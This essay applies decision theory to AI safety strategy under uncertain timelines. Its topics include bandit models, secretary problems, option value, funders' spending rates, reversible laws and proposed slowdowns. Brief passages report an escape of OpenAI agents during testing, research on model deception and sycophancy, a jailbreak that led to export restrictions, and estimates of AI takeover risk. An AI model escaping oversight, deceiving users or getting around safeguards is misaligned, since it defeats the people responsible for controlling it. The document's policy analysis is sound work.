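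*Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (Kock, Preinerstorfer and Veliyev, 2018) compares the worst-case regret of different rules for a policymaker who assigns people to treatments one at a time. If the policymaker sets the length of the trial phase without regard to the horizon *n*, the number of people to be assigned, worst-case regret grows in proportion to *n*, the fastest rate possible for any policy. If the policymaker knows the horizon, the worst-case regret of the best explore-then-commit rule grows in proportion to *n*^(2/3). An adaptive rule that ignores the horizon does better than either, at roughly √(*n* ln *n*). If the horizon became eight times as long, worst-case regret would grow about eightfold under the first rule, fourfold under the second and threefold under the third.

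The adaptive rule scores each option by its average so far plus a bonus that is larger for options with few trials, and always uses the option with the highest score. An option that has had bad luck keeps a large bonus, so the policymaker will eventually try it again.

Someone with uncertain timelines risks planning for one horizon and getting another. The table gives the expected regret for two options with a gap of 0.5 when the horizon turns out to be 100 or 1,000 rounds.

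| Plan | Regret if the horizon is 100 | Regret if the horizon is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect 100 rounds, so 12 trials each | 10 | 60 |
| Expect 1,000 rounds, so 39 trials each | 20 | 26 |
| Give each an even chance, so 30 trials each | 16 | 27 |

Preparing only for the short horizon leads to the worst result in the table, because if the horizon turns out to be long, a wrong choice does damage for hundreds of rounds. Preparing for both horizons always gives a result close to the best. The table counts every round equally, so someone who thinks that safety work has more effect under short timelines should give the 100-round case more weight and run fewer trials.

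The last row assumes that the planner has a probability for each horizon. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) studies a related game against an opponent and finds that if both sides know the distribution from which the game's length is drawn, the learner can do as well as if both knew the exact length. The paper also notes that this distribution is probably unknown in practice, and AI forecasters do not agree on one.

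So rules that work without a forecast are useful. One of the oldest is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. In each round, the chooser picks an option at random, giving each option a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* proves that this leads to at most twice as many rounds on the wrong option, on average, as the best possible policy, even if that policy uses the horizon's probability distribution and Thompson sampling does not.

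Another way is to restart the comparison in blocks that double in length. *No-Regret Learning in Partially-Informed Auctions* (2022) uses this method for a buyer who does not know how many auctions there will be, and shows that it raises the upper bound on regret by only a constant factor. A funder might compare agendas at the start of a six-month block, back the winner until the block ends, then repeat the process in a one-year block and a two-year block. The funder would be backing something most of the time even if AI arrives early, and an early mistake would last only one block if it arrives late.

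### The 37% rule

A popular rule for deciding when to stop looking comes from the secretary problem. An employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order. The employer can only rank them against one another, must hire or reject each on the spot, and cares only about hiring the single best. The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37%, then hire the first candidate who beats all of them. With many candidates, this succeeds about 37% of the time. In about another 37% of cases, the best candidate is among those rejected at the start, so the rule selects no one.

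The rule changes when the employer does not know how many candidates will come. *The Best-or-Worst and the Postdoc problems with random number of candidates* (2018) points out the extra risk that the person just rejected was the last. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 up to a known maximum, the employer should reject only about the first 13.5% of that maximum, and will succeed 27% of the time. Rejecting the first 37% of the maximum would succeed only 18% of the time.

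Sometimes no single cutoff is best. Suppose there will be either five candidates or 100, with equal probability. The employer should hire the third, fourth or fifth candidate if that candidate is the best so far, because the interviews may be about to end. If a sixth candidate appears, there must be 100, so the employer should reject everyone before the 38th and then hire the next candidate who is the best so far. This rule succeeds about 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the best single cutoff. *Secretary Problems with Random Number of Candidates* (Zhang and Jaillet, 2023) proves that if the employer knows the probability distribution of the number of candidates, some single cutoff always achieves at least 37% of the best possible chance of success. A planner who expects AI either very soon or much later is in this employer's position, and the advice is the same as for a single plan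 under a falling hazard rate.

In 1984 the mathematician F. Thomas Bruss solved a version of the secretary problem in which an unknown number of candidates arrive at random moments during a fixed period. The employer hires no one for the first 37% of the period, then hires the next candidate who is better than all the earlier ones. But this rule requires a known end date, which an AI strategist does not have.

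The other assumptions fit AI policy badly. A group that passes up one bill can often endorse a later version, and a second-best law may be nearly as good as the best. Bills also do not come in random order, because sponsors can learn from objections to earlier drafts.

### Where the models fit AI safety strategy

Bandit models fit best when a funder makes many small grants of a similar kind, results come back within months, and a failed grant loses only the money spent on it. For example, a funder could compare two programs that retrain engineers for safety research by paying for several small groups in each, counting how many graduates are doing useful work six months later, and then expanding the better program. Research agendas fit less well, because one good paper is weak evidence that the next will be good.

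Most strategic choices allow very few trials. With *d* = 0.5, the textbook formula gives the minimum of one trial per option whenever the horizon is 16 rounds or fewer, and after one trial each the worse option looks better 36% of the time. A planner with so few trials learns more from reasoning and from other people's experience. The policy group, for example, can watch how the state laws in California, New York and Illinois work out, since it cannot test a federal law 12 times.

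But watching takes time. Suppose that a result from the new agenda in the earlier example took three years to arrive instead of one, and that the funder backed the familiar agenda in the meantime. The net value of a trial would fall from 1.7 to 1.3 with ten years left, and from 0.3 to −0.1 with three years left, when the trial would not be worth running. Illinois's audits start in 2028, so on the AI Futures Project's current forecast they will come too late to guide a law meant to be in force before a superhuman AI researcher exists.

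Bandit models assume that the chooser sees the payoff after every round. An agenda's payoff is whether it makes advanced AI safer, and nobody can observe that before such AI exists. Funders therefore judge agendas by substitutes such as publications or performance on current models. If the substitute is misleading, more trials only make the funder more confident in the wrong agenda.

A trial can also do lasting damage. In a bandit problem, a bad round does a little harm, and the chooser can make up for it in the remaining rounds. Suppose instead that one of two options has a 1% chance per use of a disaster that ends the whole program. The chooser has an 89% chance of seeing no disaster in 12 trials of that option, but a 63% chance of a disaster over 100 uses. Kock and colleagues extend bandit methods to cautious policymakers who care about something other than the average, such as how badly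 the worst-off fare. Their rules still depend on trial results, and a handful of trials will rarely reveal a 1% risk. Planners have to rule out such options by argument before any trial begins.

The standard model also assumes that today's choice does not change tomorrow's options or payoffs, a limit that Lattimore and Szepesvári point out. Research agendas break this assumption because people get better at them. *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (2026) analyzes options whose payoffs rise the longer someone works on them. Under its rule, the chooser tries a sample of the options for the same number of rounds, then commits to the one with the highest latest payoff, since an average would count an agenda's weak early months against it. If the horizon is unknown, the chooser repeats this in blocks of doubling length. The guarantee is weak, because the shortfall from the best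 possible total can grow with the square root of the number of options. A funder who can run only a short trial would do better to start with three or four agendas than with 25.

Agendas can also lose value while a funder studies them. For example, continual learning could break a method for monitoring today's models, so a successful pilot in 2026 would be weaker evidence for the method in 2028. The funder should give old results less weight and retest a rejected agenda when the models change, even if its first trial went badly.

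## Waiting, taking a partial step or committing fully

A funder can drop a research agenda and return to it a year later, but someone who helps pass a law or publishes a model's weights may never be able to undo the choice. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s. An irreversible choice ends the chance to decide later with better information, a loss that ordinary accounting leaves out. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

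### The value of keeping a choice open

Two papers introduced the idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied it to protecting nature. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, considered a plan to build the Paris ring road through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

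The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the effect with a forest that a government can clear for farming or preserve. Suppose farmland is worth 80 now and 120 later, or 200 in total. The forest is worth 20 now. Later it will be worth 300 if it holds valuable genetic material and 40 if it does not, with equal probability, so preserving it forever has an expected value of 20 + 170 = 190. The government does better than either option if it preserves the forest for now, finds out whether it holds the material, and clears it only if it does not. That plan has an expected value of 20 + (300 + 120)/2 = 230. The gain of 30 over clearing at once is called the quasi-option value.

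This gain exists only if waiting brings information and clearing is irreversible, and it may be small. A study of Costa Rican forests, summarized by the OECD, found that this value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake found a large effect. Respondents wanted compensation for giving up a year of learning that was worth more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

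Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck wrote the standard textbook on the same reasoning in business investment. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives an early example, a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% interest rate, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100, so building it today is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait even though building today would be profitable on average. It should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642 or the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

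### Why the value of waiting shrinks

Pindyck points out that if the firm had to build now or never, it should build. Irreversibility matters less when a firm has less time to delay, as when a patent or mineral lease is about to expire, or when the opportunity might disappear at any moment. If a competitor had a 22% chance of taking the whole widget market during the year, waiting would be worth about $300, the same as building today.

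The table applies this to the plan worth +100 or −100, when the group is 60% confident that it is worth +100. The group can run one free study a year, each 75% reliable, and the window for acting will certainly stay open until a known date. Acting now has an expected value of 20.

| Studies left before the window closes | Value of waiting and learning | Gain over acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 30 |
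| 3 | 44 | 24 |
| 2 | 39 | 19 |
| 1 | 35 | 15 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |

Losing two of the five years removes only a fifth of the option value, while losing the last year removes half of the original value. A group with a distant, known deadline can therefore waste some time early on without losing much, but it should not waste the last year in which it can still learn something.

### When inaction is irreversible too

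In the forest example, the government loses nothing permanent by waiting. Climate economists have a harder problem because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) describes uncertainty as a reason to emit less today, since the damage may be permanent, but also as a reason to invest less in pollution control, since the equipment may prove unnecessary.

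Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a numerical example of this conflict. A policy that ends a pollutant's emissions costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion. Society can adopt it now or wait ten years to learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Adopting it now avoids $1.243 billion in expected damage but gives up $1.33 billion in expected savings from waiting, so waiting is better by $0.087 billion.

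Changing either of two assumptions reverses this result. The pollutant in the example decays by 2% a year. If it decays by only 1%, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $0.162 billion. Acting now is also better, by $0.098 billion, if society can recover 90% of the policy's cost by repealing it. On these figures, the two options break even when society can recover about 75% of the cost.

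Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty favors waiting, even when the damage is lasting. If the damage will be either $0 or $40 a ton, with the same average of $20, waiting is worth $0.506 billion more than acting now. Waiting helps if the pollutant proves harmless, because society avoids paying for a needless policy. If the pollutant proves harmful, society will adopt the policy anyway and will only regret the delay. This result depends on keeping the average fixed. News that raises the worst case without improving the best case raises the average and favors acting.

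Inaction can be irreversible in AI policy too. While a legislature studies a testing law, companies can publish the weights of dangerous models, and no later law can recall them. Suppose the window in the ±100 example is certain to stay open. Studying first for a year is then worth 35 if the delay destroys none of the benefit that a good plan could have had, but only 20, the same as acting now, if it permanently destroys a third. So the group should estimate both the chance that the window closes and how much of the law's benefit each year's delay would destroy.

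### What a partial step has to achieve

A planner can also carry out part of a plan and decide on the rest later. Suppose again that the window has a 50% chance of staying open through the year of study. Acting now is worth 20, and studying first is worth 0.5 × 35 = 17.5.

Suppose a first step delivers a quarter of the plan's effect, good or bad, and the group decides on the remaining three-quarters after the study. The first step is worth a quarter of 20, or 5. The rest is worth 0.75 × 35 = 26.25 times the chance that the window stays open.

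| What the first step does to the window | Chance that it survives | Value of the partial plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wins allies | 80% | 26 |
| Nothing | 50% | 18 |
| Provokes opposition | 30% | 13 |

If the first step has no effect on the window, the value of the partial plan is one quarter of the value of acting now plus three quarters of the value of studying first, so it can't beat the better of the two. To beat acting now, the first step has to raise the window's chance of staying open above 57%. If it lowers that chance below 48%, the group would do better to study first without starting the plan.

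A first step can also add value by improving the study. If a pilot raised the study's reliability from 75% to 90% and left the window at 50%, the partial plan would be worth 5 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 50, or about 24. A pilot that yields no information and no support lacks this advantage.

Some plans cannot be split into equally useful parts. A treaty without inspections may achieve almost nothing by itself, in which case its only value is its effect on the next step. In other cases the first part costs the least. Pindyck extended the pollution example so that each further ton costs more to cut and society chooses the size of a single permanent cut. When the first ton cost $4,000, waiting was better than making the best immediate cut, which was 36% of emissions. When the first ton cost $1,000, an immediate cut of 61% was better than waiting. The model allows only one cut, so it leaves out any effect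 a first cut has on the chance of a second.

There is still too little evidence to say whether a mild first AI law typically raises or lowers the chance of a stronger one. On Kingdon's account, a weak law can close a policy window, and Leicht thought that early pushes give opponents practice. The disclosure laws that California and New York passed in 2025 did not stop Illinois from requiring audits in 2026. But Mythos was released in between, and Illinois might have passed its law without the earlier two.

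### Anthropic's staged approach

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's position on regulation as a series of steps matched to the evidence. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or act autonomously in ways that threatened humanity. It did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main dangers. Amodei says Anthropic had met this problem in its own voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, items that turn out to matter little may take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the list omits serious risks.

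Anthropic therefore backed measures meant to preserve options and improve information, including export controls on chips, collection of data on AI's effects on jobs, and disclosure laws such as SB 53. Amodei thinks the situation changed in 2026, when Mythos showed that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity. He now wants qualified outside evaluators to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed these tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

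He would hold back stronger measures until AI resembles nuclear material more than airplanes. He does not say what those measures would be, but he wants governments to prepare now so that they can respond faster then.

Starting with disclosure has option value because it does little harm if it proves unnecessary and produces evidence for the next decision. But this approach works only if each step takes effect before the danger it addresses arrives. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that one or two more years of progress at the current pace would probably produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." He worries that governments' early actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI. The delay could easily be longer, given the SAFE AI Act's 18-month phase-in.

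Some critics think the approach is too timid as well as too slow. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI argued that the proposals fall short because governments need to restrict the development of the most dangerous systems worldwide, not only their deployment. The July escape of OpenAI's agents supports part of this objection, because the power to block releases does not by itself prevent an escape during testing. A week after Amodei's essay, the newsletter *AI #173* already described Anthropic's proposals as quaint.

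Critics also say Anthropic had its own reasons to prefer mild rules at first. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a critic's case that the company systematically tried to weaken or kill strong provisions in SB 1047, the RAISE Act and European rules. Amodei says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because of the danger of locking in requirements too early. Both accounts could be true, since a company can sincerely fear bad rules and also gain from their absence. An outsider should therefore judge the staged approach by whether Anthropic keeps supporting the next step when it restricts Anthropic's own products, as the June proposals would.

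According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, argued that any regulatory agency would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. Someone with this view has good reason to resist even a mild first step, because it makes the next one more likely. Supporters value a partial step for the same reason, so the quality they value can provoke opposition that makes the step less useful.

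### Spending in instalments

Funders routinely commit in instalments, because they can still use whatever they do not spend this year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast they should spend. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divides it each year between research, influence over the people building AI, and savings.

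Savings grow by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% eventually, as the community's capital had been growing quickly. Spending adds to a stock of research or a stock of influence, with diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research that year. Influence fades, losing half its strength in about three years, and becomes more expensive as competitors arrive. The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness, *S*, and the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given moment is

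*Q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve. The chance is 50% when preparedness reaches *S*₀, and *l* sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The model multiplies *Q* at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, discounts later dates by 2% a year to allow for other catastrophes, and adds up the results. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

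The table gives the best average rate of spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

The actual spending rate at the time was at most 3%. Short timelines raise the best rate in every row of the table. Greater difficulty lowers the best rate when timelines are long and raises it when they are short, which fits the shape of the curve. A funder who faces a hard problem and has decades to prepare can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with eight years has to spend at once.

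A simpler calculation shows where rates of this size come from. Suppose AGI has a constant chance *h* of arriving each year, savings earn nothing, and research has Cook and Corlouer's diminishing returns. To maximize the expected amount of research finished before AGI arrives, the funder should spend a fixed share of the remaining money each year, equal to

1 − (1 − *h*)^(1/0.7).

The share is 14% at a 10% yearly chance, 27% at 20% and 63% at 50%. Spreading the money out makes sense only because returns diminish, and interest on savings would be a reason to spend somewhat more slowly.

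Cook and Corlouer also modeled a "fire alarm," a moment when the funder learns that AGI is close and can spend heavily in the time left. An alarm that let the funder spend 20% of the money in the final year raised the model's measure of success by 56%. To their surprise, it also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts could reasonably conclude that this alarm has sounded, though Erdil would disagree.

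An earlier model by Michael Dickens, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gave much lower spending rates. In this model, a funder decides how much to spend once per decade, needs an unknown amount of research to prevent extinction, and can spend leftover money on good things after AGI arrives. The best rate peaks at 3% a year if the median arrival date is around 2050, and is 5% a year for the first decade if the median is ten years away. If the median is 100 years away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

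Much of the gap probably comes from how the models value leftover money. An earlier draft of Dickens's model gave leftover money no value, and the funder in that draft spent far more each decade. So a funder who expects money to be useless after AGI, or irrelevant because AI has made the world so rich, should prefer the higher rates. In both models, shorter timelines lead to faster spending.

A funder may also wonder whether to study timelines further before setting a budget. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compared two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039. A funder who moved from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, and changed the budget to match, improved the result by about 40%. The opposite move improved it by about 20%. Changes in confidence of less than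 ten percentage points gained almost nothing. More work on timelines is therefore worth paying for if it might overturn a firm belief, but a funder who is already evenly divided can usually set the budget without it.

All of these figures depend on rough inputs. Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 adjustable parameters, and Cook says each estimate got "at least five minutes" of thought and sometimes no more. They consider the model's treatment of research by outsiders its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, though delaying it is a main aim of many policy groups.

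The largest error was in the funder's wealth. People in the effective altruism movement, which funded much AI safety work, were estimated to hold $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the post appeared, wiping out his fortune and leaving many of his foundation's promised grants unpaid. Halving the starting money reduces the model's measure of success by about 31%. The model also treats savings as safe, but a donor's fortune can disappear before it is spent, which is another reason to spend sooner.

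Influence has since become more expensive, as the model predicted. Cook and Corlouer estimate that all spending on influence up to 2022 totaled about $167 million. Leading the Future, the fund that opposes strict AI laws, started with more than half that amount. Anthropic has also become a new source of money, since Amodei says it intends to give its two June policy proposals substantial financial backing.

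### Keeping a commitment reversible

Instead of a smaller commitment, people can make one they can undo. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an action's effects would fade on their own and how far someone could actively reverse them. Jeff Bezos also distinguishes decisions by their reversibility, and advises making reversible ones quickly.

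Suppose the group in the ±100 example acts now and the study continues. If the study's answer is unfavorable, someone cancels the plan, which removes 80% of its total effect, good or bad. The value of acting now then rises from 20 to 32. If cancellation could remove the whole effect, the value would be 35, the same as studying first if the window never closed.

Cancelling a law requires a legislature that can act, and the table assumes a 50% chance of that after a year. If the legislature is deadlocked, an ordinary law stays in force, but a law with an expiry clause lapses.

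| Confidence in the law | Irreversible law | Ordinary law that can be repealed | Law that expires unless renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 26 | 18 |
| 40% | −20 | −6 | 2 |

At 60% confidence, the group should want a permanent law with a review date, because with an expiry clause, deadlock would probably end a useful law. At 40%, an expiry clause makes the law just worth having. When gains and harms are equal, the preference changes at 50%. An expiry clause can win over doubters, but it has a disadvantage for supporters, particularly if the law would lapse during the years when AI is most dangerous.

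It is also hard to predict whether a measure with an expiry clause will end on schedule. The US ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006.

Anthropic (2026) released a framework alongside Amodei's essay that proposes narrower measures. A government agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. The first threshold would be based on training computation, and one based on capabilities might replace it as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Policymakers could begin with light enforcement and reconsider as evaluators gain experience. In an emergency, the agency could impose a provisional remedy, such as a ban on deployment, which would lapse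 after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department, on June 12, made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The government was concerned about a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that Anthropic called narrow. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the company redeployed Fable 5 on June 30 with a new system for blocking such attempts, and the Commerce Secretary said the government had approved it. If the restriction was a mistake, it lasted 18 days for Fable 5, whereas a release that turned out to be dangerous would have been much harder to undo.

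If-then triggers handle the opposite problem, a measure that is too strong for now but may soon be needed. Legislators can pass it in advance and have it take effect only when a defined event occurs, such as a model passing a test for helping to make biological weapons. This shortens the lead time after the warning. Suppose the disaster has a 5% chance of happening each month once the warning appears. A measure that takes 18 months to introduce has a 40% chance of taking effect before the disaster, while one that is already law and takes two months to activate has a 90% chance. The trigger must be observable, and someone must be able to replace the test when it stops working, for the reason Amodei gives about fixed lists.

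The policy group can build these features into its endorsement. It could back mandatory testing now, state which finding would make it withdraw its support, and wait until March 1 to choose among the three bills. If Senate staff then consult the group on their drafts, the partial step has improved its chances of influencing the bills later. If they decide it has taken a side in the dispute and stop listening, the group would have done better to wait.

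## When postponing the decision pays

The policy group has until March 1 to choose among the three federal bills. In the calculations so far, the group risks missing the window by waiting, in return for a study of fixed quality. Waiting may be worth more if AI systems will soon do the study better than the group's staff, or if governments and companies can push the deadline back.

### The wait calculation

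One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* considers a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. Today's rockets would take 12,000 years to get there, but a fusion-powered ship, which is possible in theory, could do it in less than 50. If engineers are likely to build one eventually, a crew should wait for it, because it would overtake any ship that left today.

*You should delay engineering heavy research*, a post from early 2025, applies this to AI safety. Because AI was making research code much quicker to produce, the post recommended leaving many projects as written notes until AI agents could carry them out. It suggests that researchers assume coding time halves every year and, before starting a large project, explain why it has to happen this year instead of in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time.

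The comparison with spaceships is loose. Suppose a project would take a year of coding today and coding time halves every year. A researcher who starts now finishes in month 12. One who waits two years needs only three months of coding but finishes in month 27, so waiting saves nine months of work and delays the result by 15 months. If the pace is fixed at the start, as it is for a ship, starting later brings an earlier finish only for projects that would take more than about 17 months today. Even this overstates the case for waiting, since a researcher can switch to better tools partway through. The advice to wait is therefore mostly about saving labor, which is a good reason to wait if the result will be just as useful later, but not if the opportunity to use it will soon pass.

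The writer applied the idea to papers they had contributed to in 2024 and judged half of them mistimed. One described a competition in attacking and defending language models. Most of the work went into building the platform, and the models it tested were soon out of date. A paper showing how to steal part of a company's model was well timed, because researchers should normally report a security flaw at once.

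The post still recommends doing some other work early, including removing obstacles for other researchers, building lasting skills, and showing policymakers how current systems behave. Work that aims to influence policy has to start early because ideas spread slowly. Under short timelines, the writer thinks such work makes sense only for people with credibility or a concrete plan for reaching the right audience. Most of the policy group's work is of this kind.

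One commenter went further and argued that hardly any work matters unless it leads someone in power to make a better decision. Another asked whether the post was an argument for speeding up AI, since only work on the better tools would always be timely. A third took it as a case for a final sprint, in which researchers prepare now and do most of their safety work just before AI becomes too strong to control, but worried about passing the best moment without noticing.

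*Slowing AI*, a post on the period just before dangerous models appear, lends some support to the sprint. During that period, researchers will have stronger models to help them and a clearer idea of which systems matter, and governments will be paying more attention. But much of this depends on people realizing that dangerous models are close.

### Which parts of strategy AI can take over

The evidence on how well AI does safety research is mixed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. All ten failures were measurable, so an agent could try a method,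 check the score and try again.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment instead, by having models choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score that high about one time in 25, and this was the best of several models, so luck may account for some of the result. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

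Strategic deliberation looks more like the second task. When the policy group asks whether a testing law would do more good than harm, it has no score that improves as it gets closer to the answer. It has no reliable expert labels either, because such a law has no track record. A model's answers might differ from the experts' because the model's are better. But if the experts are usually right, a better judge would still agree with them well over half the time, so a score near chance is not evidence that the model's judgment is better than theirs.

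Some of the group's work has checkable answers. An AI system could compare the three bills clause by clause, list the state rules each would displace, or recalculate the group's thresholds when a forecast changes. The group can leave these jobs until late February, when they may take less effort, and have its staff work now on whether an agency would replace weak tests or keep them.

### Help that arrives just before the deadline

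AI may become good at strategic judgment. For the ±100 plan at 60% confidence, acting now was worth 20, and a 75% reliable study was worth 35 if the plan could still take effect afterward. Under the same condition, a 90% reliable AI study would be worth 50. Waiting for the AI study therefore beats acting now if there is more than a 40% chance that the plan can still take effect afterward.

That chance may be low, since AI that can judge strategy well can probably also do AI research well. The help and the event that closes the window might arrive close together. Suppose the gap between them averages 12 months, with a constant hazard rate, and an action started today would certainly take effect in time.

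| Lead time of the action | Chance that there is still time | Value of waiting for AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 39 |
| 11 months | 40% | 20 |
| 18 months | 22% | 11 |
| 4 years | 2% | 1 |

Waiting could be reasonable for a group that wants a company to change its testing procedure, but not for one that wants a treaty. If the gap averaged only three months, waiting would be worth 18 even for the company procedure, slightly less than acting now.

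The table assumes that the AI study is instant. Running many copies of an AI researcher may not make it so, as Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory with twice the inputs can always make twice as many goods, but two research teams may do the same work twice. If the speed of research grew with the square root of the number of copies, 100 copies would need about five weeks to do a year's work, rather than four days. Crucial considerations are especially hard to study in parallel, because people often see the next objection only after accepting the last one. The group would also need time to decide whether to trust the answer, and AI help does not shorten a law's phase-in period.

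### Pushing the deadline back

Other strategists would rather lengthen the time available. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, has estimated the risk of an AI takeover at different levels of effort to prevent one. He put the risk at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort, meaning perhaps ten people inside each company implementing safety measures. He first put it at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He has since raised that second figure to about 19%, using somewhat different definitions, and thinks much depends on how well governments carry out the agreement.

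On the newer figures, making such an agreement ten percentage points more likely would lower the risk by 2.6 points, compared with 3.8 on the older ones. That is still a large effect, but only part of it comes from extra time to think. Companies would also use the time to apply safety measures, and the agreement would restrain them directly. The numbers are one researcher's tentative judgment, and the change from 7% to 19% suggests that such estimates are unstable.

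In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of such a slowdown, with Greenblatt among its contributors. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal under which neither country has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead. Even with the delay, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

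In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it raises. In the forum discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, participants disagreed about how much time is enough. One commenter preferred tight limits on computing power, which might provide 15 to 30 years. Another wanted a longer pause to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could make the decision. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising intelligence across the whole population would take at least 40 years.

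Someone who only wants to finish deliberating gets much of the benefit from a short delay. In the ±100 example with a known deadline, the first year of study adds as much value as the next four combined.

Some readers doubted that the plan would hold. One argued for legal limits on sharing AI research, because even if data centers were restricted, researchers could still discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The author who replied was open to stricter measures if the political will appeared, but thought limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks. Another reader objected that the scenario assumes political leaders will adopt the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and that it ignores the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies.

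OpenAI has also proposed a slowdown. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on November 30 that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

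Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good results. The limit would gain no time if companies could make their models more capable without changing their perplexity. Still, two leading companies are now discussing how to pace their work, and they may be able to settle their technical dispute over the measure.

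### Why gaining time takes an early commitment

The slowdown in *AI 2040* depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. If a treaty with inspections takes four years, as assumed earlier, negotiations should have started in 2025. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts make the timing worse. People who want a slowdown therefore have to commit to one now, before they have finished studying it.

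The ±100 example gives a rough estimate of what a slowdown is worth to one group. If a slowdown raised the chance that the window stays open through a year of study from 50% to 80%, studying first would be worth 28, which is 8 more than acting now. A small group is unlikely to change the odds of an international slowdown by more than a fraction of a percentage point, so its own gain hardly justifies campaigning for one. But a slowdown would also benefit safety researchers and everyone else who is still deliberating. A group that counts only its own benefit will therefore campaign too little, and if every group reasons this way, nobody gets the extra time.

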